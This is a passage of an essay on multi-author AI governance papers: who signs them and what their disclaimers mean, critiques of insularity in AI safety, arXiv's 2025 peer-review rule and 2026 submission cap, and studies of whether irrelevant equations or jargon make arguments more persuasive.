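*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) develops the first recommendation of the 2020 report, outside audits, by setting out what they should involve. Auditors would see confidential information and examine a whole company, including models that it uses only internally. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The authors recommend that frontier AI developers generally meet the lowest level and that the leading ones soon meet the second, but they concede that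 the two highest are not yet feasible.

Some of these authors had a commercial or professional interest in more auditing, because it could bring their employers more work. METR and Apollo Research test AI models, UL Solutions certifies products, and the AI Underwriting Company offers insurance for AI. These authors also know a lot about auditing, which is presumably why Brundage wanted them.

The table gives the size of each coalition paper. The affiliation counts follow the title pages, some of which list departments of one university separately or include "Independent".

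| Date | Authors | Subject | Number of authors | Affiliations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2018 | Brundage and colleagues | Malicious use of AI | 26 | About 15 |
| April 2020 | Brundage and colleagues | Checking developers' claims | 59 | 30 |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | Testing for extreme risks | 21 | 12 |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Regulating frontier models | 24 | 22 |
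| July 2023 | Ho and colleagues | International institutions | 11 | 9 |
| November 2023 | Seger and colleagues | Open release of models | 22 | 17 |
| February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues | Control of computing power | 19 | 15 |
| January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues | Auditing AI companies | 48 | 28 |

### How the July 2023 paper divided the work

The regulation paper is a typical example of the procedure. Six people led it, and symbols beside their names show roughly what they did. All six helped to convene the group and set the paper's direction. Anderljung, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe also did writing and research, while Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone edited and gave detailed input. The suggested citation names all six before "et al.", so they get most of the public credit.

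The other 18 authors are listed alphabetically, and nothing shows which of them did more. According to the title-page note, an author's contribution could be writing, editing, research, detailed feedback or taking part in a workshop on a draft.

Anderljung and colleagues also thank 35 people for feedback, including Jeremy Howard, who later attacked the proposal. Several others had just co-written the May paper on testing, including its first author, Toby Shevlane. Minor authors may differ little from readers who gave helpful feedback.

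Other papers divide the work differently. For the 2020 report, specialists drafted the parts they knew about, such as secure chips or privacy, and revised them as comments came in. Outside reviewers read parts of it, but nobody formally refereed the whole. The 2018 report lists its authors in order of contribution. The 2024 paper on computing power does so approximately and marks the eight who contributed most. The International AI Safety Report has a much longer hierarchy, with a chair, lead writers, chapter leads, core writers, a wider writing group and several kinds of adviser.

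### Who stands behind the text

The disclaimers have changed as well. In 2018, a note in the margin warned only that workshop participants might not endorse every finding, which suggests that the authors did. The 2020 note extended the warning to all the authors except the five corresponding authors, who therefore endorsed the whole report. Brundage and colleagues explained that, with so many authors and topics, it was hard to ensure that everyone fully supported all of the content.

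The July 2023 disclaimer is a single sentence with no such exception. Seger and colleagues repeated it word for word four months later, and the 2024 note has the same effect. Read literally, these notes leave nobody committed to the whole text. The lead authors surely believed most of what they wrote, but an official could not hold anyone to a particular sentence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has a note that its 48 authors, except for Brundage, the corresponding author, do not necessarily endorse everything in it. By contrast, the International AI Safety Report does not necessarily represent even the views of Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it.

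These disclaimers may be better than requiring full agreement. If all 59 authors in 2020 had needed to agree with every sentence, the group would have had to cut most of the interesting ones or lose many of the specialists. With a disclaimer, a lawyer can correct the legal section without first forming an opinion on chip design. The problem is that readers see the names at the top of the page and can miss the disclaimer, which is in small print.

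### What an author list certifies

In many scientific fields, journals expect every author to approve the final version and take responsibility for it. Authorship of a coalition paper shows only that a person contributed something and was willing to be publicly associated with the result. That is still some evidence of quality, since a well-known researcher would probably refuse to sign a paper they thought was foolish.

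The list also shows what expertise the drafters could call on. The regulation paper was co-written by two people from Akin Gump, an American law firm, and by Korinek, an economist, so the group included people who could catch a basic mistake about law or economics.

A long author list does not show that many people checked every page. In the introduction to the paper on open release, Seger and colleagues warn that the risks could become so severe that "the benefits of open-sourcing outweigh the costs", which is the opposite of what they argue everywhere else. This is plainly a slip, and the abstract states the point correctly, but the error remained in a paper with 22 authors and nine people thanked for comments.

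Dividing a report by speciality has a similar effect. If an expert on secure chips worked mainly on the chip section, readers can infer little from that person's name about the recommendation on rewards for finding bias. The 2020 report has 59 authors and ten recommendations, but far fewer people may have closely examined any one recommendation.

An official who recognises a famous name in a paper's author list can't tell whether that person wrote a given recommendation or disagreed with it. The authors could solve much of this by publishing a table showing which recommendations each of them supports. None of the papers has one, perhaps because it would draw attention to disagreements and make people more reluctant to sign.

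### Whether authors buy agreement with vagueness

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues discussed the ethical principles that AI developers and researchers had been publishing. They wrote that people can interpret such principles in different ways, and that agreement on them can hide deeper disagreements. The same might be true of papers with dozens of authors.

The 2026 auditing paper has 48 authors and is more specific than the 2018 report, which has 26. The 2018 report asks policymakers and researchers to collaborate, while the auditing paper recommends an assurance level for each group of developers and calls for a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because researchers knew far more about AI governance by 2026, but it shows that a large group can be specific.

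Vague wording is only one way to get a large group of authors to sign the same report. The 2020 report made modest requests, such as a recommendation that one or more AI laboratories measure in detail the computing power used for a single project, which few people would oppose. The 2024 report described options without recommending any, so an author could sign it while opposing the limits on chips it discussed.

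Two reports from 2023 took clear general positions but left open the hardest question, which was what the restrictions should cover. Seger and colleagues said some models would be too risky to release but did not say which, and asked developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to work out detailed rules. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to regulate frontier models but said it was not their role to determine exactly what the regulation should cover.

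Some of this vagueness was honest uncertainty, and admitting the gap was better than inventing a precise legal definition to look decisive. But ignorance and disagreement can produce the same vague sentence, which makes it hard for a reader to tell them apart. The difference matters because more research might cure ignorance but won't necessarily settle a dispute about values. Sastry and colleagues are unusually helpful because they say that they disagree among themselves.

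Leaving the choice open also has a drawback, because a government that already favours one of the 12 mechanisms in the 2024 paper could cite 19 experts in support of it, even though several of them might oppose it. The authors tried to prevent careless use by explaining how the mechanisms could go wrong and suggesting safeguards, such as excluding small-scale computing, but they could not control which parts officials would read.

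The Singapore Consensus goes furthest in avoiding disagreement, because it leaves out policy research and concentrates on technical priorities. Song and colleagues describe comments and revisions but no vote, so "consensus" seems to mean that participants found the text acceptable after commenting on it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort the priorities into seven policy areas, and the area for cyber misuse alone covers attack forecasting, harder tests, defensive tools, faster repairs, monitoring of agents, tests of open models and incident reports. People can agree on such a long list without giving up their own topic, but it doesn't tell a research funder what to cut.

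The authors describe the 2026 report as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, but in its summary they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt good safety practices. Many readers would call that a mild policy position.

### How often the same people sign

Anderljung, Avin, Leung, Whittlestone, Lewis Ho, Noam Kolt and Divya Siddarth co-wrote both of the best-known 2023 papers. They make up a third of the May paper's authors and slightly less of the July paper's. If an official read both that summer and found that they supported each other, that was partly because the same people had written them.

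The overlap in authors continues through the series. The eight papers in the table have 230 author credits, shared among 165 people. Brundage and Anderljung each co-wrote six of the papers, and Avin and Bengio each co-wrote five. Every paper lists Brundage or Anderljung, and four list both, but 131 of the 165 people co-wrote only one. A small core has kept organising these papers, bringing in mostly different people each time. The eight are among the better-known examples and not a random sample, so the overlap in the wider literature may be lower.

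Some of the same people worked on the newer reports convened by governments. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and helped plan both Singapore meetings. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann were lead writers of the 2026 Singapore report, advised on or helped write the second safety report, and signed the auditing paper. The auditing paper's first reference is to the 2025 edition of the safety report, with which it shares six authors.

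Someone who finds the same warning in the safety report, the Singapore Consensus and a coalition paper should count it as fewer than three independent opinions, though that doesn't make the claims wrong.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety

Some critics see a broader problem in the field many of these authors come from. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety as an "epistemic culture", a community with its own habits for producing and judging knowledge. They trace how people interested in AI safety, existential risk and effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) formed one community, and examine how its ideas develop and spread through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

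They worry that a small group with shared assumptions has gained a lot of influence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as describing close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and an outsized effect on policy. The danger is a monoculture, in which people rarely question an assumption because everyone they work with shares it. *Contesting AI Safety*, an essay on Tech Policy Press, takes a similar view and cites Ahmed and colleagues on a culture that drives much of today's AI research and policymaking.

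The early history of coalition papers fits this account fairly well. At least 14 of the 36 people at the 2017 Oxford workshop came from four organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. But the resulting report also had authors from a digital rights group, a security company and a defence think tank, who had no obvious reason to share the others' assumptions.

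Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth rather than explore parallel ones, so their study can't show that AI safety is more insular than other specialities that advise governments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, offers some comparison. It found that researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics mostly keep to their own field and that the links between the two are fragile.

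*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the charge that ties to effective altruism and related movements encouraged uniform views and excluded outsiders, but adds that AI safety has since expanded to include technical governance and the safety of whole systems. Later author lists are consistent with this expansion. The 2026 auditing paper's authors include lawyers, insurers and a product-testing company, and the International AI Safety Report's include prominent sceptics.

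A small expert community also has advantages. In 2018 few people knew much about both machine learning and regulation, and those who did were likely to know each other. People who have worked together before can write quickly and already agree on what their terms mean, which matters when the technology changes every few months. They also have a reputation to protect, so they have reason to be careful, because they will need the same colleagues for the next paper. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

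Whether a small group of authors is a problem depends on what it claims. Twenty specialists who know each other are probably better than a representative sample of the public at judging whether an auditor can detect a secret change to a model. They have no such advantage in deciding how much inconvenience, expense or lost openness people should accept to avoid a disaster that may never happen. The coalition papers make both kinds of claim, often in one recommendation, under the same list of authors.

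*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes to address insularity with rules that would require researchers to share their materials and document their work, so that outsiders could check it. That would help with factual claims, but outsiders who object to how much risk a report's authors accept would need a say in the draft. The 2020 report's authors say it involved too few such people.

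## Why governance researchers use arXiv, and what arXiv accepts

A coalition paper can appear in a journal, on its organisers' website or on arXiv. Journals are slow, and a web page has little academic standing. arXiv is attractive mainly because it is nearly as fast as a website and looks much more like a journal. Since October 2025, though, its computer science section has required position papers to pass peer review before posting, which removes most of the speed advantage for such papers.

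### Speed and free access

Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, list several reasons for the growing use of preprints in this field, including the delay caused by peer review. Citing a 2013 study of academic publishing, they say that review can take from six months to two years. At that pace, a journal that received "Frontier AI Regulation" in July 2023 would have published it between January 2024 and July 2025, too late for officials preparing for the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

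Speed is a good reason to post a preprint, but most preprint authors also send the paper to a journal, so speed doesn't explain why some never do. The July paper's 24 authors may have seen little benefit in a round of revisions when readers already had the text. Guha and colleagues, who examined whether AI regulation is feasible, avoided the delay differently. They published their recommendations as a Stanford policy brief in 2023 and the full argument in a law review in 2024.

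How quickly a paper needs to come out also depends on what it claims. A comparison of the latest models can be out of date within months, while an argument about whether to license developers or hold them liable for harm stays relevant much longer. Many coalition papers contain both, so they need to come out while the comparison is still current.

arXiv also has the advantage of being free to read, unlike many journals, so officials whose departments have no subscription can read anything on it. But a PDF on a think tank's website is free too, so free access is a reason to avoid paywalls, but not to choose arXiv in particular.

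Suh and colleagues also mention early feedback. Under arXiv's *Policies for specific content types*, a critic can give feedback by posting a "comments-on" paper about another arXiv paper, and the original authors can post a reply. The comment needn't stand alone as a full article, but each critic can post only one per paper and must add any later points by revising it. In principle, this could work a little like public peer review.

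The July paper got much of its feedback before anything was posted, and Jeremy Howard published his criticism as a web essay. Feedback therefore seems a weak reason to post such papers to arXiv, at least when the authors already know most of the people whose comments they want.

### Identifiers, search engines and technical readers

Papers on arXiv get a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to a document even if its web address changes. Stanford Libraries recognised this as one reason computer scientists post reviews and position papers there. After arXiv tightened its rules in 2025, the library reminded Stanford authors that they could get a DOI immediately without arXiv by depositing the paper in the university's own repository.

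Academic search engines also index arXiv thoroughly, while a report on an organisation's website may be harder to find and can disappear when somebody redesigns the site. University repositories mostly solve this problem too.

Many machine-learning researchers look through arXiv's daily lists of new papers, and authors can also list a cs.CY paper under a technical category. A governance paper on arXiv may therefore reach researchers who would never visit a think tank's website. This matters a lot for a proposal like "Model evaluation for extreme risks", which needed technical researchers to build the tests it described, and less for a paper proposing that a government create a licensing agency.

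Habit is probably another reason policy papers appear on arXiv. Researchers at AI companies routinely post their work there, so it is the obvious place for a policy paper they help write. Suh and colleagues say that these companies release important results as preprints to move quickly, shape public discussion and attract staff. One of their examples, AlphaFold, is a poor one, because DeepMind published its main AlphaFold papers in *Nature*.

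Posting on arXiv also gives a proposal standing among researchers, though this advantage is the hardest to test. In 2023 the best-known case for licensing was on arXiv, while Howard, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case against it in a web essay and a newsletter. The case for licensing shared a server and a citation format with a large amount of serious science, whether or not it was better argued. Authors who want researchers to take a proposal seriously have reason to value that association.

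These are only plausible motives. Suh and colleagues took their reasons from earlier literature and did not ask any authors why they had posted, though they recommend interviews as a next step.

### How often refereed papers on AI policy cite arXiv

Suh and colleagues also tried to measure the shift towards preprints. They searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for items from 2015 to 2024 with the keywords "AI" and "policy". They filtered the results for the United States, Europe and South Korea, and counted how many cited at least one arXiv paper. Their yearly tables add up to 13,376 publications, of which 4,674, or about 35%, cited arXiv. These totals may count a paper twice if it has authors in two regions.

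| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 2017 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 2018 | 31.4% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 2019 | 36.4% | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| 2020 | 28.5% | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| 2021 | 43.6% | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| 2022 | 45.0% | 33.9% | 43.6% |
| 2023 | 50.4% | 40.9% | 44.9% |
| 2024 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 42.2% |

The share rose steeply in all three places. Suh and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 sped up the change, but their figures give this little support. The largest one-year rise in the United States, 23 percentage points, came in 2018, before either event. Europe's rise that year was also its largest, by a small margin. The American share fell in 2020, when the pandemic began. It reached 50% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, but by 2024 it was lower than in 2022.

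The share of American researchers' papers that cited arXiv fell in 2024 because the total number of papers grew by 42%, while the number citing arXiv grew by only 6%, from 545 to 580. Perhaps ChatGPT drew in researchers from fields that rarely use arXiv, although the study can't confirm this.

The explanation for South Korea is also doubtful. Suh and colleagues describe steady growth there and credit a national strategy for open research. But South Korea's share jumped by almost 17 percentage points in 2021, more than in either of the other regions that year. South Korea also had so few papers at the start (32 in 2018) that its early percentages mean little.

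The study has other weaknesses. Suh and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and their text sometimes contradicts their tables. For instance, the text puts Europe's share in 2024 at 48.1%, while the table has 38.4%. The tables are probably right, since their percentages match the counts beside them. The search terms also included "policy", which in reinforcement learning means the rule an AI system follows to choose its actions. Some of the 13,376 publications may therefore be engineering papers unrelated to government, and AI engineers cite arXiv constantly.

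The study also counts all citations equally, whether a law professor cites the GPT-4 technical report to explain what a chatbot can do or relies on a coalition paper's case for licensing. The results are decent evidence that people who write refereed papers on AI policy have become comfortable citing arXiv, but they don't show how many policy researchers post there.

### What arXiv's content rules exclude

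arXiv's rules would have allowed its moderators to turn away many of the best-known governance papers. Besides opinion pieces, political material and proposals for future research, *Policies for specific content types* excludes workshop summaries and very short work. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI grew out of a workshop, and the July 2023 paper asks governments to regulate an industry.

Such papers could still get in for two reasons. The exclusions describe what arXiv "typically" does, which leaves room for exceptions. And arXiv loosely defines the research article, the main type of submission it accepts, as a complete final draft. Like other submissions, an article should interest professional researchers. Position papers and review articles are on neither the accepted list nor the excluded one, so moderators had to decide whether a proposal was an article or an opinion piece.

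A moderator could reasonably have called the July paper an article because it has data and technical appendices. The 2018 report was more than a workshop summary because its authors added so much of their own research. arXiv's ban on proposals for future research is presumably meant to exclude plans for studies that haven't been done yet, so it has little to do with proposals for new laws.

This discretion favours proposals that look like research. arXiv would reject a two-page call for licensing as an opinion piece or as very short work, but might accept the same call at the end of a forty-page paper. The preference has some merit, since the longer paper gives readers more evidence to check. But it also encourages authors to add technical material to a political recommendation, whether or not the recommendation depends on it.

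Outsiders cannot easily tell how consistent arXiv's moderators have been, because rejected papers leave no public trace. For *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tried and failed to get data on papers submitted to arXiv but not posted. arXiv may have rejected many proposals similar to the famous ones without outsiders knowing.

### The 2025 rule on position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section took away much of this discretion by requiring peer review for review articles and position papers. Authors must now send proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it, The Decoder reported. The section made the change because it was receiving large numbers of these papers, many of them written with AI.

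arXiv maintained that this was not technically a change of policy. That is consistent with its lists, which had never promised to accept position papers. Elazar and Antoniak call it a de facto change, which is a better description from an author's point of view. An unrefereed position paper that might have gone up within a day in 2023 now needs months of review first.

There has been some confusion about whether the rule applies to cs.CY, where most AI governance papers go. The Decoder reported that the rule did not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology. This covers research papers in cs.CY but does not mean the whole category is exempt.

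arXiv's own announcement, *Attention Authors*, applies the rule to reviews and position papers in its computer science category, which includes cs.CY. Elazar and Antoniak, who discussed their work with arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, and with Thomas Dietterich, the chair of its editorial advisory council, also assume that cs.CY is covered. The likeliest reading is therefore that the exemption depends on the kind of paper and not on the category. A study of how hiring software treats different applicants could still go up without peer review, but a paper arguing that governments should license the software could not. Moderators may be more lenient with cs.CY in practice, though without data on rejections this is hard to check.

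Under this reading, the July 2023 paper would now have to pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv would consider it. The obvious route is the refereed position paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS, but they have fixed deadlines that may not match a government's timetable.

Authors in a hurry can publish on their own websites or use another archive. SocArXiv, one alternative for social scientists, was mostly unavailable when arXiv's rule began. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI, though it accepted some empirical social science about AI case by case. SocArXiv's director said the pause was meant to relieve its moderators, give them time to write a policy and encourage authors writing about AI to go elsewhere (Cohen, 2026). In the winter after arXiv changed its rule, authors therefore had fewer places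 to post an unrefereed essay on AI policy than at any time since the genre became popular.

Authors could also respond by writing a different kind of paper. A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that an initial filter sorts submissions by title and abstract alone, and that a human moderator makes the final decision on any it flags. Authors who put a new dataset or experiment in the abstract, and leave the recommendations for the last section, would probably have a better chance of getting their paper accepted. If the data are good, this could improve governance proposals, but it could also add charts that have little bearing on the recommendations.

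The rule also changes what a paper's appearance on arXiv implies. If moderators apply it strictly, a position paper that first appeared in the computer science section in 2026 has passed peer review somewhere, while one from 2023 may not have been reviewed at all. The two look much the same, so a reader has to check the date.

### How much of cs.CY the rule could affect

Elazar and Antoniak examined whether the evidence supported the new rule. They collected 138,244 papers from 2020 to 2025 in the ten most common computer science categories, and used a language model to separate reviews, surveys and position papers from the rest, based on titles and abstracts. The model scored 92% on F1 when checked against 200 papers they had labelled by hand. F1 is a measure that penalises both missed papers and wrongly included ones.

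They also used software to estimate how many papers in each category were AI-written.

| Category | Reviews and position papers | Estimated AI-written papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers and Society (cs.CY) | 49.2% | 20.2% |
| Software Engineering | 23.4% | 10.6% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Computer Vision | 2.4% | 7.0% |

The cs.CY category had by far the highest share of reviews and position papers. When Elazar and Antoniak sorted the papers by topic instead, safety research had the highest share, at 59.7%. They conclude that the rule could remove nearly half of cs.CY papers but only about 3% of computer vision papers.

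The estimate of nearly half is better treated as an upper bound, because it assumes that arXiv would lose every paper in the group, while the rule still admits those that a journal or conference has accepted. If half of them had passed peer review before their authors posted them, the rule would cut about a quarter of cs.CY. Some of the remaining papers would be posted after acceptance, so the rule would only delay them.

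How much an exemption would change the estimate depends on its scope. If arXiv exempted all of cs.CY, the rule would remove no papers there. If it exempted only research papers about society, the estimate would barely change, because the model had not classified most of those as reviews. This narrower exemption would mainly help papers that the model had misclassified, and cs.CY may have many of them because its authors often combine an argument, a review of earlier work and some original data in one paper. Elazar and Antoniak acknowledge that their labels reflect a typical computer scientist's idea of a review, which may not suit such work.

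The study also doesn't separate position papers from reviews. A survey of research on AI in schools and a plan for an international AI agency both count towards the 49.2%, so the figure doesn't measure how much of cs.CY is policy proposals.

Elazar and Antoniak make a strong case that the rule can do little to reduce the number of AI-written papers. One detector, Pangram, flagged 43% of computer science reviews and position papers from 2025 as AI-written, compared with 23% of other papers. But arXiv receives far more papers of other kinds. By their estimate, it received about 4,800 AI-written reviews and position papers that year and about 26,800 other AI-written papers. On those figures, even a perfectly enforced rule would not have affected about 85% of the AI-written papers.

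These numbers are probably too high, because they are based on titles and abstracts. When the two researchers ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58%. Many authors seem to use AI to write or polish the abstract but write much of the rest themselves. Correcting for this would lower both totals, so it doesn't strengthen the case for the rule.

arXiv could reply that it was trying to save its moderators' time, and that an AI-written review is particularly easy to produce and particularly tedious to assess. Elazar and Antoniak concede that this may have been the real motive, though they doubt that it will remain a good one as AI gets better at producing ordinary research papers. Their figures also give arXiv some support on cs.CY, which had the highest estimated share of AI-written papers of all ten categories.

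### The 2026 limit on submissions

A year later, arXiv limited how many papers each person can submit. Since 1 October 2026, the limit has been two papers per calendar month, in any category, with no more than three active at once. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific submitters case by case, according to Gault (2026).

arXiv's main reason was the workload. The 40,363 submissions in September 2026 also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, Boboris wrote in the announcement. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how quickly anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to deal with the few people far above it. Boboris called the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI heavily. arXiv still allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, but it complained of narrow papers with little in them and of authors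 who split one study into several.

Dietterich also argued from fairness. In a statement that Gault quotes, he said a fairly small group of authors was submitting many poor papers and taking a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks. A delay of weeks matters to governance researchers who chose arXiv for its speed, although it is still much shorter than journal review.

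arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the limit slowed growth. The limit can't stop growth that comes from new people submitting one or two papers each.

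Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets its supply of volunteers determine how much science enters the record. With AI tools and automated laboratories, researchers can go from a question to a result in days. Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Avasthi acknowledges that arXiv is under pressure, noting that submissions to its artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years.

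The objection is stronger for laboratory results than for policy proposals. Other chemists might use all ten sound results that a chemist produces in a month, but a governance researcher with ten proposals is competing for the attention of the same few officials and would probably do better to choose the best two.

The limit should hardly affect coalitions, since even the busiest organisers of coalition papers publish only a few a year. It also applies only to whoever submits the paper, so large groups can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. The July 2023 paper has 24 authors, who could in theory submit 48 papers a month between them.

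Independent authors have to submit all their papers themselves, but few write more than two serious policy papers a month. The limit of two submissions a month is most likely to hurt them because rejected submissions count towards it, as Avasthi notes. Someone who misjudges whether a paper is research or opinion uses up one of that month's two submissions.

The other recent changes matter more to them. Library Learning Space reported that newcomers can no longer use a university email address in place of an endorsement, and that Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to fraudulent submissions. A coalition can ask a co-author who has posted in the same arXiv section before to submit the paper, while a newcomer working alone has to find an endorser.

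The peer-review rule is also harder on people without an institution behind them. If arXiv rejects a coalition's position paper, the organisers can publish it on a think tank's website and email it to officials they already know. An independent author may have only a personal blog. Before the rule, arXiv gave that author's unrefereed position paper the same kind of page, identifier and daily listing as one from OpenAI or Oxford.

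## Whether mathematics and technical formatting make policy arguments more persuasive

Governance papers on arXiv often have the charts, references and appendices of a machine-learning paper. This material can improve an argument, as when a calculation exposes a hidden assumption or a chart shows that a trend is real. But it may also work as a credibility cue, a feature other than the argument that makes readers trust a text more. If so, some readers would be just as impressed by a chart unrelated to the recommendation.

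Researchers can separate these effects by adding worthless technical material to a text. If readers then rate the text more highly, they must be responding to its appearance. Several experiments have found this effect, but it is mostly small and varies a lot between readers.

### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who moved into social science, suspected that researchers in his new field sometimes used mathematics to make papers look impressive. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether this works. Eriksson recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100.

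Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects, and the symbols in the equation didn't correspond to anything in the research.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation (points) | Standard deviation |
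| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education and other fields | 31 | 13.9 | 23.3 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 21.2 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 16.0 |
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 21.0 |

The equation produced a small overall gain of about 0.2 standard deviations. The gain was about 0.3 standard deviations among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.6 in the mixed group that includes education. The equation made no clear difference to people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, and the 16 medical graduates were too few to show much about its effect on them.

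The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training explains the difference between fields but did not test this, and people who choose science degrees may differ from others in many other ways.

The participants were paid 50 cents for a task that took about five minutes, and they could not look up how the researchers had used the equation. An official who reads only the abstract of a long paper is in a similar position, but usually has more time, more at stake and colleagues to ask.

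### Irrelevant neuroscience and jargon

Psychologists have studied a similar effect of neuroscience much more thoroughly. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while a bad one restated the finding. Some versions also attributed the curse to brain circuits seen in scans, which added nothing to the explanation.

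Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to good and bad explanations, and asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts how satisfying the explanations were. The added neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students. It didn't have this effect on the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when it was included.

In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues repeated the study online with slightly edited material and 430 participants. They also found that the neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But the pattern was different among 887 biology and biochemistry students, who rated explanations of the curse of knowledge in class between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to 2, the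 students gave the good explanation an average of 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The average for the bad explanation rose slightly, from −0.04 to 0.07.

The classroom result comes from one of the 18 findings. In the online study, ratings varied about as much from finding to finding as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with only one or two texts can mislead. This concern applies to Eriksson's experiment, which used two abstracts and one equation.

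*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) provides the best overall estimate. It combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants in total and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. At that size, if one person reads a text with the neuroscience and another reads it without, the first gives the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the neuroscience made no difference. The paper found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true average may be smaller. The results also varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a large positive one.

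They also found that irrelevant neuroscience had more effect on how satisfied people felt, or how well they thought they understood, than on jury verdicts or how convincing they found the material. Similarly, an official might feel better informed after reading a technical paper without becoming much more willing to adopt its proposal. Neuroscience text also had a stronger effect than brain images. Michael and colleagues (2013) had earlier concluded from ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people that a brain image has little or no influence on whether readers agree with an article.

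*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) is probably the best account of when technical language works. Its nine experiments, with 6,698 people, compared circular explanations with complete ones. One circular explanation was that some candy sparks when crushed because crushing candy can result in visible light. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" made circular explanations more satisfying by 0.68 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. It made no clear difference to complete explanations, which became less satisfying when jargon replaced plain words.

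Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Even invented terms such as "dryholysis" had the effect. The effect shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation, probably because they then realized that the jargon had not filled the gap.

If this applies to policy papers, technical language makes a well-argued proposal harder to read and little more persuasive. It adds the most persuasive force when the argument skips a step, such as when a paper moves from a measurement to a recommendation without defending the value judgement in between. Officials have some protection, because anyone turning a paper into a workable rule will need to supply the missing step.

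### Graphs and formulas in advertising

*Blinded with Science* (2014), by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University, is the most widely reported study of technical appearance and probably the weakest. Tal and Wansink showed people information about a medicine, and 67.7% of those who saw only text believed it would reduce illness, compared with 96.6% of those who also saw a bar graph repeating what the text said. In another experiment, readers who saw a chemical formula expected an anti-inflammatory drug to work for 5.9 hours, while those who saw a description in words expected 3.8 hours, according to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014).

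These effects are large, but the three experiments had only 61, 56 and 57 participants, according to Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters. With about 30 people in each group, the difference in the first experiment was eight or nine people.

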